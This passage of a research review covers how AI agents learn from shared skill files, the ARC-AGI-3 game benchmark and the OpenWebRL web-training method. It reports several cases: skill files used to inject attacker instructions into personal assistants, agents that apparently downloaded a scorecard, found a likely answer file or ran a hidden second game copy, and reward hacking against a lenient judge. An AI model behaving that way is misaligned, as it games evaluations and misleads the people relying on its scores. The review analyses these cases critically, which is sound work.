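| The benchmark's own, supplied directly | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Found by search, with the benchmark's own in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
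| Found by search, without the benchmark's own | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

*SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark from November, proposes measuring how much a skill's content helps agents separately from how much they lose by having to find it. Applied to Claude's scores here, this method gives a gain of 15.8 points from supplying the right skills and a loss of 11.1 points, about 70% of that gain, from having to search for them.

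The best search method found about two-thirds of the right skills in its first five results. The agents then had to decide which to open. Even when given the right skills directly, Claude opened all of them in only 49% of runs. When the list also included irrelevant skills, that share fell to 31%.

When the researchers removed the benchmark's own skills from the collection, Claude's gain from using skills was only three points, and Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills. The differences are small, but they suggest that weaker models may have trouble ignoring unhelpful skills.

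Liu and colleagues then let the agents adapt the skills they found. An agent attempted the task, judged its own work, rewrote the useful parts of several skills as one, and started the task again. When the collection included the right skills, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without the right skills, it didn't help Claude.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks designed without skills in mind, Claude scored 57.7% with no skills, 61.4% with skills it found and 65.5% after adapting them. Part of the last gain may have come from the agent having already explored the problem once. Testing this would require a comparison with an agent that could make a first attempt and take notes, but had no skills to adapt.

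### Relevant skills are not always useful

In a study also from October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a skill that helps one agent also helps another. They ran three models in three harnesses on all 87 SkillsBench tasks. The benchmark's skills raised the overall score of all nine model-harness combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 tasks (36.8%), the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

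For example, the skills for an exam-scheduling task favour integer programming, a mathematical method that can be hard to set up. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three attempts without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three with the same skills in the same harness. In one of these runs, the solver process stopped early and GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method.

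The 36.8% figure is probably too high, because each combination had only three attempts under each condition. One extra success or failure was enough to count as a gain or loss, and some of these changes must be due to chance.

The researchers also tested public skills on the 23 tasks that need only one skill. A model ranked the candidates by relevance, and agents tried the top five.

| Skill supplied | GPT-5.5 in Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode |
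|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 29.0% | 17.4% |
| Most relevant public skill | 42.0% | 40.6% | 14.5% |
| Public skill that best covers the required steps | 46.4% | 44.9% | 20.3% |
| The benchmark's own | 49.3% | 44.9% | 18.8% |

For a task on cleaning laboratory results, the top-ranked skill converted medical units, but only if the agent already knew which units the data used. The next skill also covered incomplete records and values outside the normal range. Cheng and colleagues therefore broke each task into basic steps and ranked the same five skills by how many of those steps each one supported. The new top-ranked skill did better than the old one with all three models.

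This is a sensible way to choose, but the evidence for it is still limited. Each percentage comes from 69 attempts, so the improvements of 4.3 to 5.8 points amount to three or four more successes per model.

### SkillClaw: learning from many users

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improves shared skills by pooling sessions in which different people's agents use them. It is designed for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that carries out tasks on a user's computer. If ten people's assistants use the same skill and three fail, comparing the failed sessions with the successful ones may show what the skill is missing.

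During the day, SkillClaw records each session, including the user's request, the agent's actions and any error messages. It groups the sessions by the skills they used. At night, another agent reads each group and decides whether to revise the skill, create a new one or make no change. The system then uses idle computers to run the old and new versions on tasks from that day. If the new version does better, every user's assistant receives it the next morning.

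The researchers simulated eight users over six days, using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max for every role. They reported results for four of the six categories in WildClawBench, a benchmark for this kind of assistant.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Nights with an accepted revision, out of nights with a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 1 of 3 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 1 of 5 |
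| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 32.0% | 3 of 5 |

The accepted revisions were mostly practical. One added a check that a file exists before the agent reads it. Another replaced a loose description of how to write an executive summary with a strict sequence of steps. In a separate small test, the success rate on saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% once the skill covered details such as where to save it. Interpreting deadlines, which depends more on judgement, improved only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

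But some of the main results can't have come from better skills. The entire gain in the safety category appeared on the fifth day, after a night when the skills didn't change. The second increase in search, from 30.0% to 34.6%, also followed a night without changes. On both nights, the system retested the existing skills and got a higher score. The table therefore includes some luck, and a lucky score stays in it because the researchers report only the best set of skills so far.

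The agents also learned from the same benchmark that measured their progress. In one image-recognition task, a revised skill helped an agent find a file called `gt_boxes.json`. The "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", so the file may have contained the correct answers. Ma and colleagues present this as an example of the agent handling missing files better. SkillClaw's design is promising, but testing it properly would require new tasks and a comparison group of agents whose skills stay fixed.

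### Harmful and careless instructions

Sharing skills also spreads their faults, because agents tend to follow the instructions in a skill they open. Li cites a study, ClawSafety, which found that attackers can use skill files to slip instructions into personal assistants with broad access to a user's computer. Careless authors can also cause problems, as the thousandfold unit error shows. These systems mainly check whether skills are useful. SkillClaw keeps a revision if it improves task performance, so it could accept one that also does something the user never wanted. SkillEvolver's audit looks for copied answers and for scripts that agents ignore, rather than unwanted actions. Running agents in isolated containers, as SkillsBench does, limits the damage, but a personal assistant is useful partly because it can reach real files and accounts. Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing what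 a skill does and when agents will open it before deploying it, since an agent may run its scripts without asking. They did not measure how many harmful skills such a review would catch.

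## ARC-AGI-3: working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how an agent copes when nobody has already worked out a procedure that it could read in a shared skill file. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI, built 135 small puzzle games for it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The agent has to experiment, infer the rules, work out what counts as winning and use what it has learned on harder levels. Its weights stay fixed and it starts every game afresh, so it can keep what it learns only in its context or in files it writes during that game.

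The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and 100% in November. The models improved a great deal, but the test conditions also became more favorable. In September, one model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on what its harness let it remember.

### What the player sees

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time, by pressing a key, clicking a cell or undoing the last move. Nothing moves between turns, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, for instance that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

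Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine several rules. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the game g50t, in which the player can "rewind", creating a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. Later levels require several ghosts to stand on switches while the player moves through. The player has to discover these rules by pressing keys.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It published 25 of the games, uses another 55 (the semi-private set) to test commercial models, and reserves the remaining 55 for a competition.

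### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, proposed in 2019 that researchers measure intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency instead of by skill at particular tasks. A system is more efficient in this sense if it needs less experience to become good at something new. A program that has played a million rounds of a game may beat a person who has played ten, but the person learned more efficiently.

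ARC-AGI-3 measures experience in actions. Every move counts, whether the agent is exploring or carrying out a plan, while reasoning and running code do not. Each level has this score:

level score = min((h / a)², 1.15)

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the agent took. Because of the squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

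Suppose a game had only three levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 115% (144% before the cap) |

The game's score would be (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1.00 + 3 × 1.15) / 6, or 95%. If the agent had never finished the third level, it would have scored 37.5%.

The paper's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132% on the third level. This is probably an error, because the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum, as does the formula in Fox and colleagues' paper, which used the official scoring software.

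The human baseline has also changed. At launch it was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could then set the standard, so in April the foundation switched to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The paper calls the new baseline the "upper-median best human", for example the third-best of four or five finishers. With five finishers this is the ordinary median, and with four it is the slower of the middle two. The foundation's September analysis uses the term "median", which differs only in rounding.

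All these baselines leave out people who never finished the level, so matching the baseline is harder than matching a typical player. The launch announcement gives the human score as 100%, but this means only that each game was solved by some players. In the published records of the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 people finished the game bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

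### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same bare interface and carries the model's visible replies forward as notes. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that the model's developer offers for long conversations. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter version. By default, neither harness lets the model run code.

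| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider Adapter |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that does not name the harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra used a provider adapter. Claude Opus 5 might have scored higher at another level of reasoning effort, but ARC Prize had time to test only one (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

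Other companies' models soon came close to the top score. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72%, though the list doesn't show how much the harness contributed to either score. Many models remain far behind, such as DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash, which scored 5.81% in October.

The foundation's own competition requires programs to be open source and run offline, so they can't call a commercial model. According to Faisal, the research group Tufa Labs won it in December with a score of 72.56%.

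### How models failed in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs from when the best models still scored below 1%. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but not its purpose. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth action, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen one key rotate the container and another apply paint, but it never connected the two observations and scored zero.

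Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its moves testing rules the game didn't have.

Winning a level sometimes did harm by reinforcing a false belief about the game's rules. On the first level of ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character, but the level could be won despite this mistake, and the model finished it in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. An agent can evidently learn a false lesson within one game, just as it can store one in a library.

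### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down rules in its own compact notation. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured parts. Astra's notes included the plan `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. It also noted where to click for each operation, such as `rotate=(49,18)`. Astra's notes linked each control to its effect and put the steps in order, whereas Opus 4.7 had seen similar effects in cd82 without connecting them.

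Claude Opus 5 had done an earlier version of this in July. It translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported.

Astra also needed little experience. At its highest reasoning effort, with the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models tended either to miss the rules altogether or to understand them and play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games.

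These observations don't show that the notation caused the high scores, because a model that understands a game better will also write better notes about it.

They also don't show how much of its skill Astra acquired during play. A model trained on thousands of similar games would recognise many rules instead of working them out. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the foundation's earlier puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for numbered cells, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

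Some evidence suggests that Claude Opus 5 has the same problem. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less on those games than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games but can't tell what data Anthropic used. ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games protect well against memorised solutions but less well against training on similar games.

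### Programs that imitate the game

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness by Fox and colleagues that lets a model write and run code. Astra built separate tools for each game, much as Alita builds tools for practical tasks. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with `maze_solver.py`. It then added `combat_solver.py` for fighting and `patrol_solver.py` for moving guards, and used another script to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

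These programs work because the games follow fixed rules. An agent that has coded the rules correctly can try thousands of plans in its own copy of the game, without using up actions in the real one, and then carry out the best plan.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built a harness in which the agent writes a Python model of the game and a separate program checks whether the model reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. When the agent carries out a plan, the harness compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first mismatch so the agent can correct the model. The harness also repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with simpler general rules. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%.

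Agents with this much freedom sometimes found shortcuts. In an earlier version of Rodionov's harness, one agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material about the game it was playing. Another seems to have started a second copy of its game to test moves that wouldn't count. Rodionov blocked both shortcuts and discarded the old results.

PRO-LONG gives the agent fewer instructions. It saves every action and the resulting screen to a log that the agent can search with code. Over five runs of the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with PRO-LONG. The same coding agent averaged 24.0% without the log.

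Most of that gain depended on the agent being able to run programs on the log. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, about the same as when it had a full set of tools but no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and permission to write and edit files accounted for the rest of the gain. In the game m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, the agent coded the rules of movement and searched for routes of more than 50 steps. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

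*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with NVIDIA's harness, which is also of this kind, and 13.3% with the official one. NVIDIA's agents maintained working code models for 22 of the 25 games.

### Why the model's memory mattered so much

Astra scored 99.9% without running any code, so the gap between its two official results can't be due to programs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation based on the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Like other recent models, Sol reasons privately before it replies. The official harness discarded this reasoning after each action and kept only the moves and brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

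When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also wrote about a sixth as much, because it no longer had to start its analysis over.

Astra's results on the semi-private games show an even larger difference:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
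| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra needed a lot of reasoning at each turn to make up for what it had lost with the Standard harness, but the amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter.

The bottom row doesn't fit OpenAI's explanation very well. If "none" turns private reasoning off, there was no reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. In that case, compaction or something else in how the adapter handles the conversation must account for much of the gain. OpenAI says both of its changes helped Sol but gives a score only for the two together, and ARC Prize did not test them separately on Astra either.

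With the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then wrote more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness does keep.

### Which harness is the fair test?

ARC Prize designed its official harness to measure the model alone. In its paper, ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system should not need help that people have tailored to the task, and that a score achieved with a clever harness partly reflects the intelligence of whoever built it. As evidence, it cites an early version of PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Two games are limited evidence, and Fox and colleagues later found that PRO-LONG raised scores on the full public set by an average of 18 points across several models.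 Harnesses can therefore help with more than a few chosen games, although the Duke researchers had access to public games while developing theirs.

OpenAI's complaint was narrower. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so it considered the official harness a handicap that no customer would choose.

Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can switch on. He acknowledges a "potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers it acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. The same article mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If it did, the July scores of Sol and Opus 5 aren't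 strictly comparable, even though both are official.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports of the September result, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

The Provider Adapter is the better test of whether a model can learn a new game, because an agent that learns within its context needs to keep that context, and the human testers kept their memories between moves. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models. It also lets people read everything the model carries forward, while the reasoning the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize. Results from PRO-LONG and similar harnesses belong in a separate category, because no human tester had a code interpreter or even a notepad.

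### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence. It notes that the games have deterministic rules (the same action in the same situation always has the same result) and closed goals, which a player either reaches or doesn't. Once an agent has written a correct copy of a game in code, the copy therefore stays correct. But websites change without warning, as SkillWeaver's stored functions showed, and many real jobs have no clear end point.

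The score also doesn't include the cost of thinking. Astra used experience more efficiently than people did, but its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

Finally, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether learning lasts beyond a single game. Astra's notes on s5i5 helped it with later levels of s5i5, but it had no chance to use them in a later game. Fox and colleagues came closer to testing this with NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. They let GPT-5.6 keep its log through five attempts, and its best score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. But all five attempts were in the same dungeon, so the agent may have gained as much from knowing the map as from learning to play.

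## OpenWebRL: training a model on live websites

OpenWebRL, released in June 2026, changes a model's weights through practice on live websites, whereas SkillWeaver leaves the model unchanged and saves what it learns on a website as functions. In OpenWebRL, a small model first imitates a few hundred successful runs by a larger one. It then attempts about 2,200 tasks while another model judges the results, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenWebRL* that the small model's average success rate on three web benchmarks rose from 39.3% to 68.4%, and that more than half of the gain came from practice.

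The small model is Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba with about 4 billion weights. At each step it receives a screenshot, the page's address and the open tabs, and chooses from 13 actions such as clicking, typing, scrolling and giving a final answer. The harness compares the page before and after each action and reports the difference in a line of text. For example, a field may now contain "New York, NY" instead of what the agent typed, a change that is easy to miss in a screenshot.

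### Imitating 412 runs

The tasks came from *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 300,000 web tasks. Yang and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, attempt about 15,600 of them four times each, and GPT-4.1 judged which attempts succeeded. They used only runs from one part of the collection, keeping the shortest successful run for each task and limiting the number of runs per website, which left 412 runs on 70 sites. Training the small model to reproduce the larger model's reasoning and actions raised its average success rate to 52.0%.

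A version that imitated 1,900 runs started well but soon stopped improving during practice, and it finished below the version that imitated 412. The researchers suspect that heavy imitation leaves a model less able to change. They also selected the larger set less carefully, so the quality of the examples may matter as much as the number.

### A round of practice

During practice, 80 to 100 browsers run at once, each isolated so that a crash or a leftover cookie in one doesn't affect the others. The model attempts each task five times, and the attempts differ because it chooses its words and actions partly at random.

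GPT-4.1 then judges each completed attempt using the task, the final answer, a log of the actions and three recent screenshots. In one example, the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. It searched a health site for dentists, applied the five-star filter and named one 0.2 miles away. The judge marked the attempt as a failure because the search location was set to Quincy, Washington, and nothing showed that Quincy was near 98011.

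A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. An attempt that ends because the model kept writing commands the harness couldn't read earns −1. Once the system has 48 usable groups of five attempts, it adjusts the model's weights, and the updated model makes the next batch of attempts. The researchers ran 90 of these rounds with a limit of 15 steps per attempt, then 50 more with a limit of 30. The main run took about 300 hours of computing on NVIDIA's B200 chips.

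### Turning rewards into updates

A reward of 1 doesn't show how much the model should learn from an attempt, since success on an easy task is nothing unusual. OpenWebRL therefore uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers had earlier used to train models on mathematics. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

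Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0:

- The mean is 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433.
- The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73.
- Each failed attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

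If three of the four had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only +0.58, and the one failure −1.73. Unusual results therefore change the model most. In OpenWebRL's groups of five, a single success has an advantage of +2 and each failure −0.5.

The same advantage applies to everything the model wrote during an attempt. A pointless click in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the useful ones, and a sensible search in a failed attempt becomes less likely. These errors tend to cancel out only over many attempts, which is one reason the method needs so many. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model on live websites with GRPO, but added penalties for individual steps that failed or achieved nothing.

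GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. For each token, training compares the probability under the updated model with the probability when the model made the attempt. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A is the advantage, training maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

Here "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token from a successful attempt has become 28% more likely, or one from a failed attempt 20% less likely, training on that batch stops moving its probability further in that direction. Yang and colleagues trained on each batch twice. With three passes, the model kept earning high rewards during training, but its test results peaked early and then fell.

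### When every attempt fails

If the attempts in a group all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from such a group because no attempt is better than the others. OpenWebRL discards these groups, which concentrates training on tasks the model can do only some of the time.

This is the main reason to start with demonstrations. If the model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, all five attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁵. About 90% of groups contain no success when the success rate is 2%, compared with about 33% when it is 20%. Even after the demonstrations, OpenWebRL made about 54,000 attempts, while its 140 rounds of updates needed about 33,600. Technical failures and groups with identical rewards probably account for most of the difference.

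Some models need demonstrations before they can learn through practice. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) started with a model that failed every task on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on popular websites. Imitating demonstrations raised its success rate to 14.9%, and the model could then improve through practice. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also stresses the importance of imitation before practice.

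OpenWebRL's model could already complete about a third of the tasks on a harder benchmark, so it didn't need demonstrations to improve through practice. Without them, though, its success rate stayed about ten percentage points lower. The difference was greatest on hard tasks, where practice added 22.3 points with demonstrations and 2.3 without them.

### How much practice added

Yang and colleagues tested the model on 595 WebVoyager tasks, 300 longer Online-Mind2Web tasks across 136 websites, and 150 DeepShop shopping tasks with several requirements each.

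| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitating 412 runs | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After practice (OpenWebRL-4B) | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Larger model that supplied the runs | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

Practice added between 14 and 20 percentage points on each benchmark. After practice, the small model also outscored the much larger one it had imitated, so it must have learned something the demonstrations didn't teach. MolmoWeb-8B, which is twice the small model's size and was trained by imitation on more than 278,000 runs, scored 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web.

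The agent also became more efficient, averaging 8.9 steps per task late in training, down from 14.0 at the start. The share of steps in which it reasoned about an obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. These percentages are rough because the researchers measured them by searching for particular phrases.

GPT-4o and o4-mini judged the final tests, while GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards. This separation makes the result more convincing than SIMA 2's test on a fixed list of tasks, where one model both supplied the rewards and judged the test, though all three OpenWebRL judges come from OpenAI and may make similar mistakes. The researchers removed practice tasks that overlapped with the tests, but they favoured popular websites, so the agent may have practised on some of the sites where it was later tested.

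The official scores also depend on a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and reduces blocking. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts made without it and found that 51 failed because of access problems, such as pages that wouldn't load or sites that blocked the agent. Another 27 failed because of faulty reasoning, often because the agent lost track of a requirement such as colour or price. In 13, the agent misread the page or clicked the wrong thing, and the other nine involved unclear tasks or mistakes by the judge.

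OpenWebRL-4B did about as well overall as the commercial agents in the paper, though Google's Gemini computer-use preview had a slightly higher average across the three benchmarks, at 69.3%. On Online-Mind2Web, the Gemini preview scored 57.3%, OpenAI's computer-use preview scored 58.3% and GPT-5 scored 57.7%. The commercial agents' scores come from other papers, where the agents had up to 100 steps instead of 30 and the websites may have been different.

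All of these commercial models date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how OpenWebRL performs against the current leading agents. The paper has no results for the much newer models that led ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the agent needs to remember

The agent keeps only its latest screenshot to save space in the context, but it keeps all its earlier reasoning and the harness's reports on its actions. Yang and colleagues tested these choices in versions trained with at most 15 steps per attempt.

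| What the agent kept | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Two latest screenshots instead of one | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| No text reports on its actions | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| No earlier reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Removing the earlier reasoning hurt performance the most, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3. On Online-Mind2Web, the version without it scored below the 47.0% the model had reached before any practice. This may be partly because the demonstrations had taught the model to work with its earlier reasoning available.

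The number of steps allowed during practice also affected the model's score on Online-Mind2Web. The full model, which began with a limit of 15 steps and later practised with 30, scored 67.0%. Allowing 30 steps from the start gave 65.4%, and a limit of 10 gave 60.7%, probably because many of the tasks need more than 10 steps.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

GPT-4.1 judged about 43,200 attempts in a typical training run for about $545, or just over a cent each. To avoid this cost, Yang and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion weights to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 attempts. An agent trained with this cheaper judge averaged 68.3% on the three benchmarks, almost exactly the same as with GPT-4.1.

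The cheaper judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of a separate set of 500 attempts. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, so this figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. On AgentRewardBench, which uses experts' verdicts, about 27% of the attempts the cheaper judge passed were failures. Those attempts came from other agents and lacked the text reports the judge normally uses, so it may do better on OpenWebRL's own attempts.

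Such mistakes can teach the agent to get a pass from the judge without doing the task. Suppose all five attempts at the dentist task give a wrong answer. An accurate judge fails them all, so training discards the group. But a less accurate judge might pass one because its answer includes a name, a distance and a five-star rating. That attempt gets an advantage of +2, so training makes everything in it more likely, including the confident answer and the failure to check the location.

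The updated model then gives more answers of this kind and the judge passes more of them, so the average reward rises even though the agent is no better at finding dentists. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without the model knowing about the judge or intending to fool it, because training favours whatever earns a reward, and a plausible answer can be easier to produce than a correct one.

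Reward hacking occurred when Yang and colleagues used the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B model as the judge. The agent earned higher rewards during training than it did with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but it did substantially worse on Online-Mind2Web, where a different judge scored it. Rewards alone would have made Qwen3-VL-8B look like the better judge. The specially trained judge was about the same size and didn't cause this problem, so the difference came from its training.

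A judge can also go wrong by scoring every step of an attempt instead of the final result. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, the judge's scores were too generous, and the agent performed worse after training than before.

Bai and colleagues made their judge stricter by giving it a list of facts to confirm for each task. In a comparison with human verdicts on 80 attempts, GPT-4o passed fewer failed attempts when it had the list, but it also rejected more successful ones. This is usually an improvement, because rewarding a failure tends to do more harm than missing a success.

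### WebRL, PAE and WebGym

Earlier systems had trained models through practice on websites. *WebRL* (Qi et al., 2025) trained a text-based agent on private copies of five sites and turned its failures into new practice tasks. The 8-billion-weight model's score on a version of WebArena rose from 4.8% to 42.4%, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4-Turbo. But the researchers ran the sites themselves, so the agent didn't have to deal with redesigns or blocking.

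PAE moved training to live websites and had a model invent the tasks, often from only the website's name. Training raised the agent's WebVoyager score from 14.9% to 22.3%, and its score on 85 websites it had never visited from 9.1% to 16.3%. The model that supplied the training rewards also judged those tests, but the agent improved from 18.0% to 24.6% on simplified WebArena tasks, where programs checked the results.

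Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2VL-7B to propose tasks and judge attempts, and their agent's success rate on WebVoyager rose to 21.7%, although Qwen2VL-7B itself completed only 1.4% of the tasks. The judge doesn't have to be a better agent than the model it trains, because recognising that a task is complete, such as filling a shopping cart, is easier than completing it.

WebGym increased the variety of tasks. Its training set covers more than 127,000 websites, and each of its 1,167 test tasks uses a site that is not in the training set. Practice raised the test score of a model with 8 billion weights from 26.2% to 42.9%. This is stronger evidence than OpenWebRL's that an agent's skills transfer to new websites. Variety also helped, since the best score was 31.0% instead of 34.5% when Bai and colleagues left out half of the subject areas.

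PAE and WebGym train the model only to repeat its own successes. When Yang and colleagues tried this, the agent's success rate on live sites fell below 30%, while GRPO raised it above 50%. They conclude that this kind of imitation is not enough. WebGym's results suggest that imitation can work when the range of tasks is much wider. OpenWebRL had only about 2,200 tasks, and WebGym's agent also began to get worse when it practised repeatedly on a small set of hard tasks.

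### Practising on predicted pages

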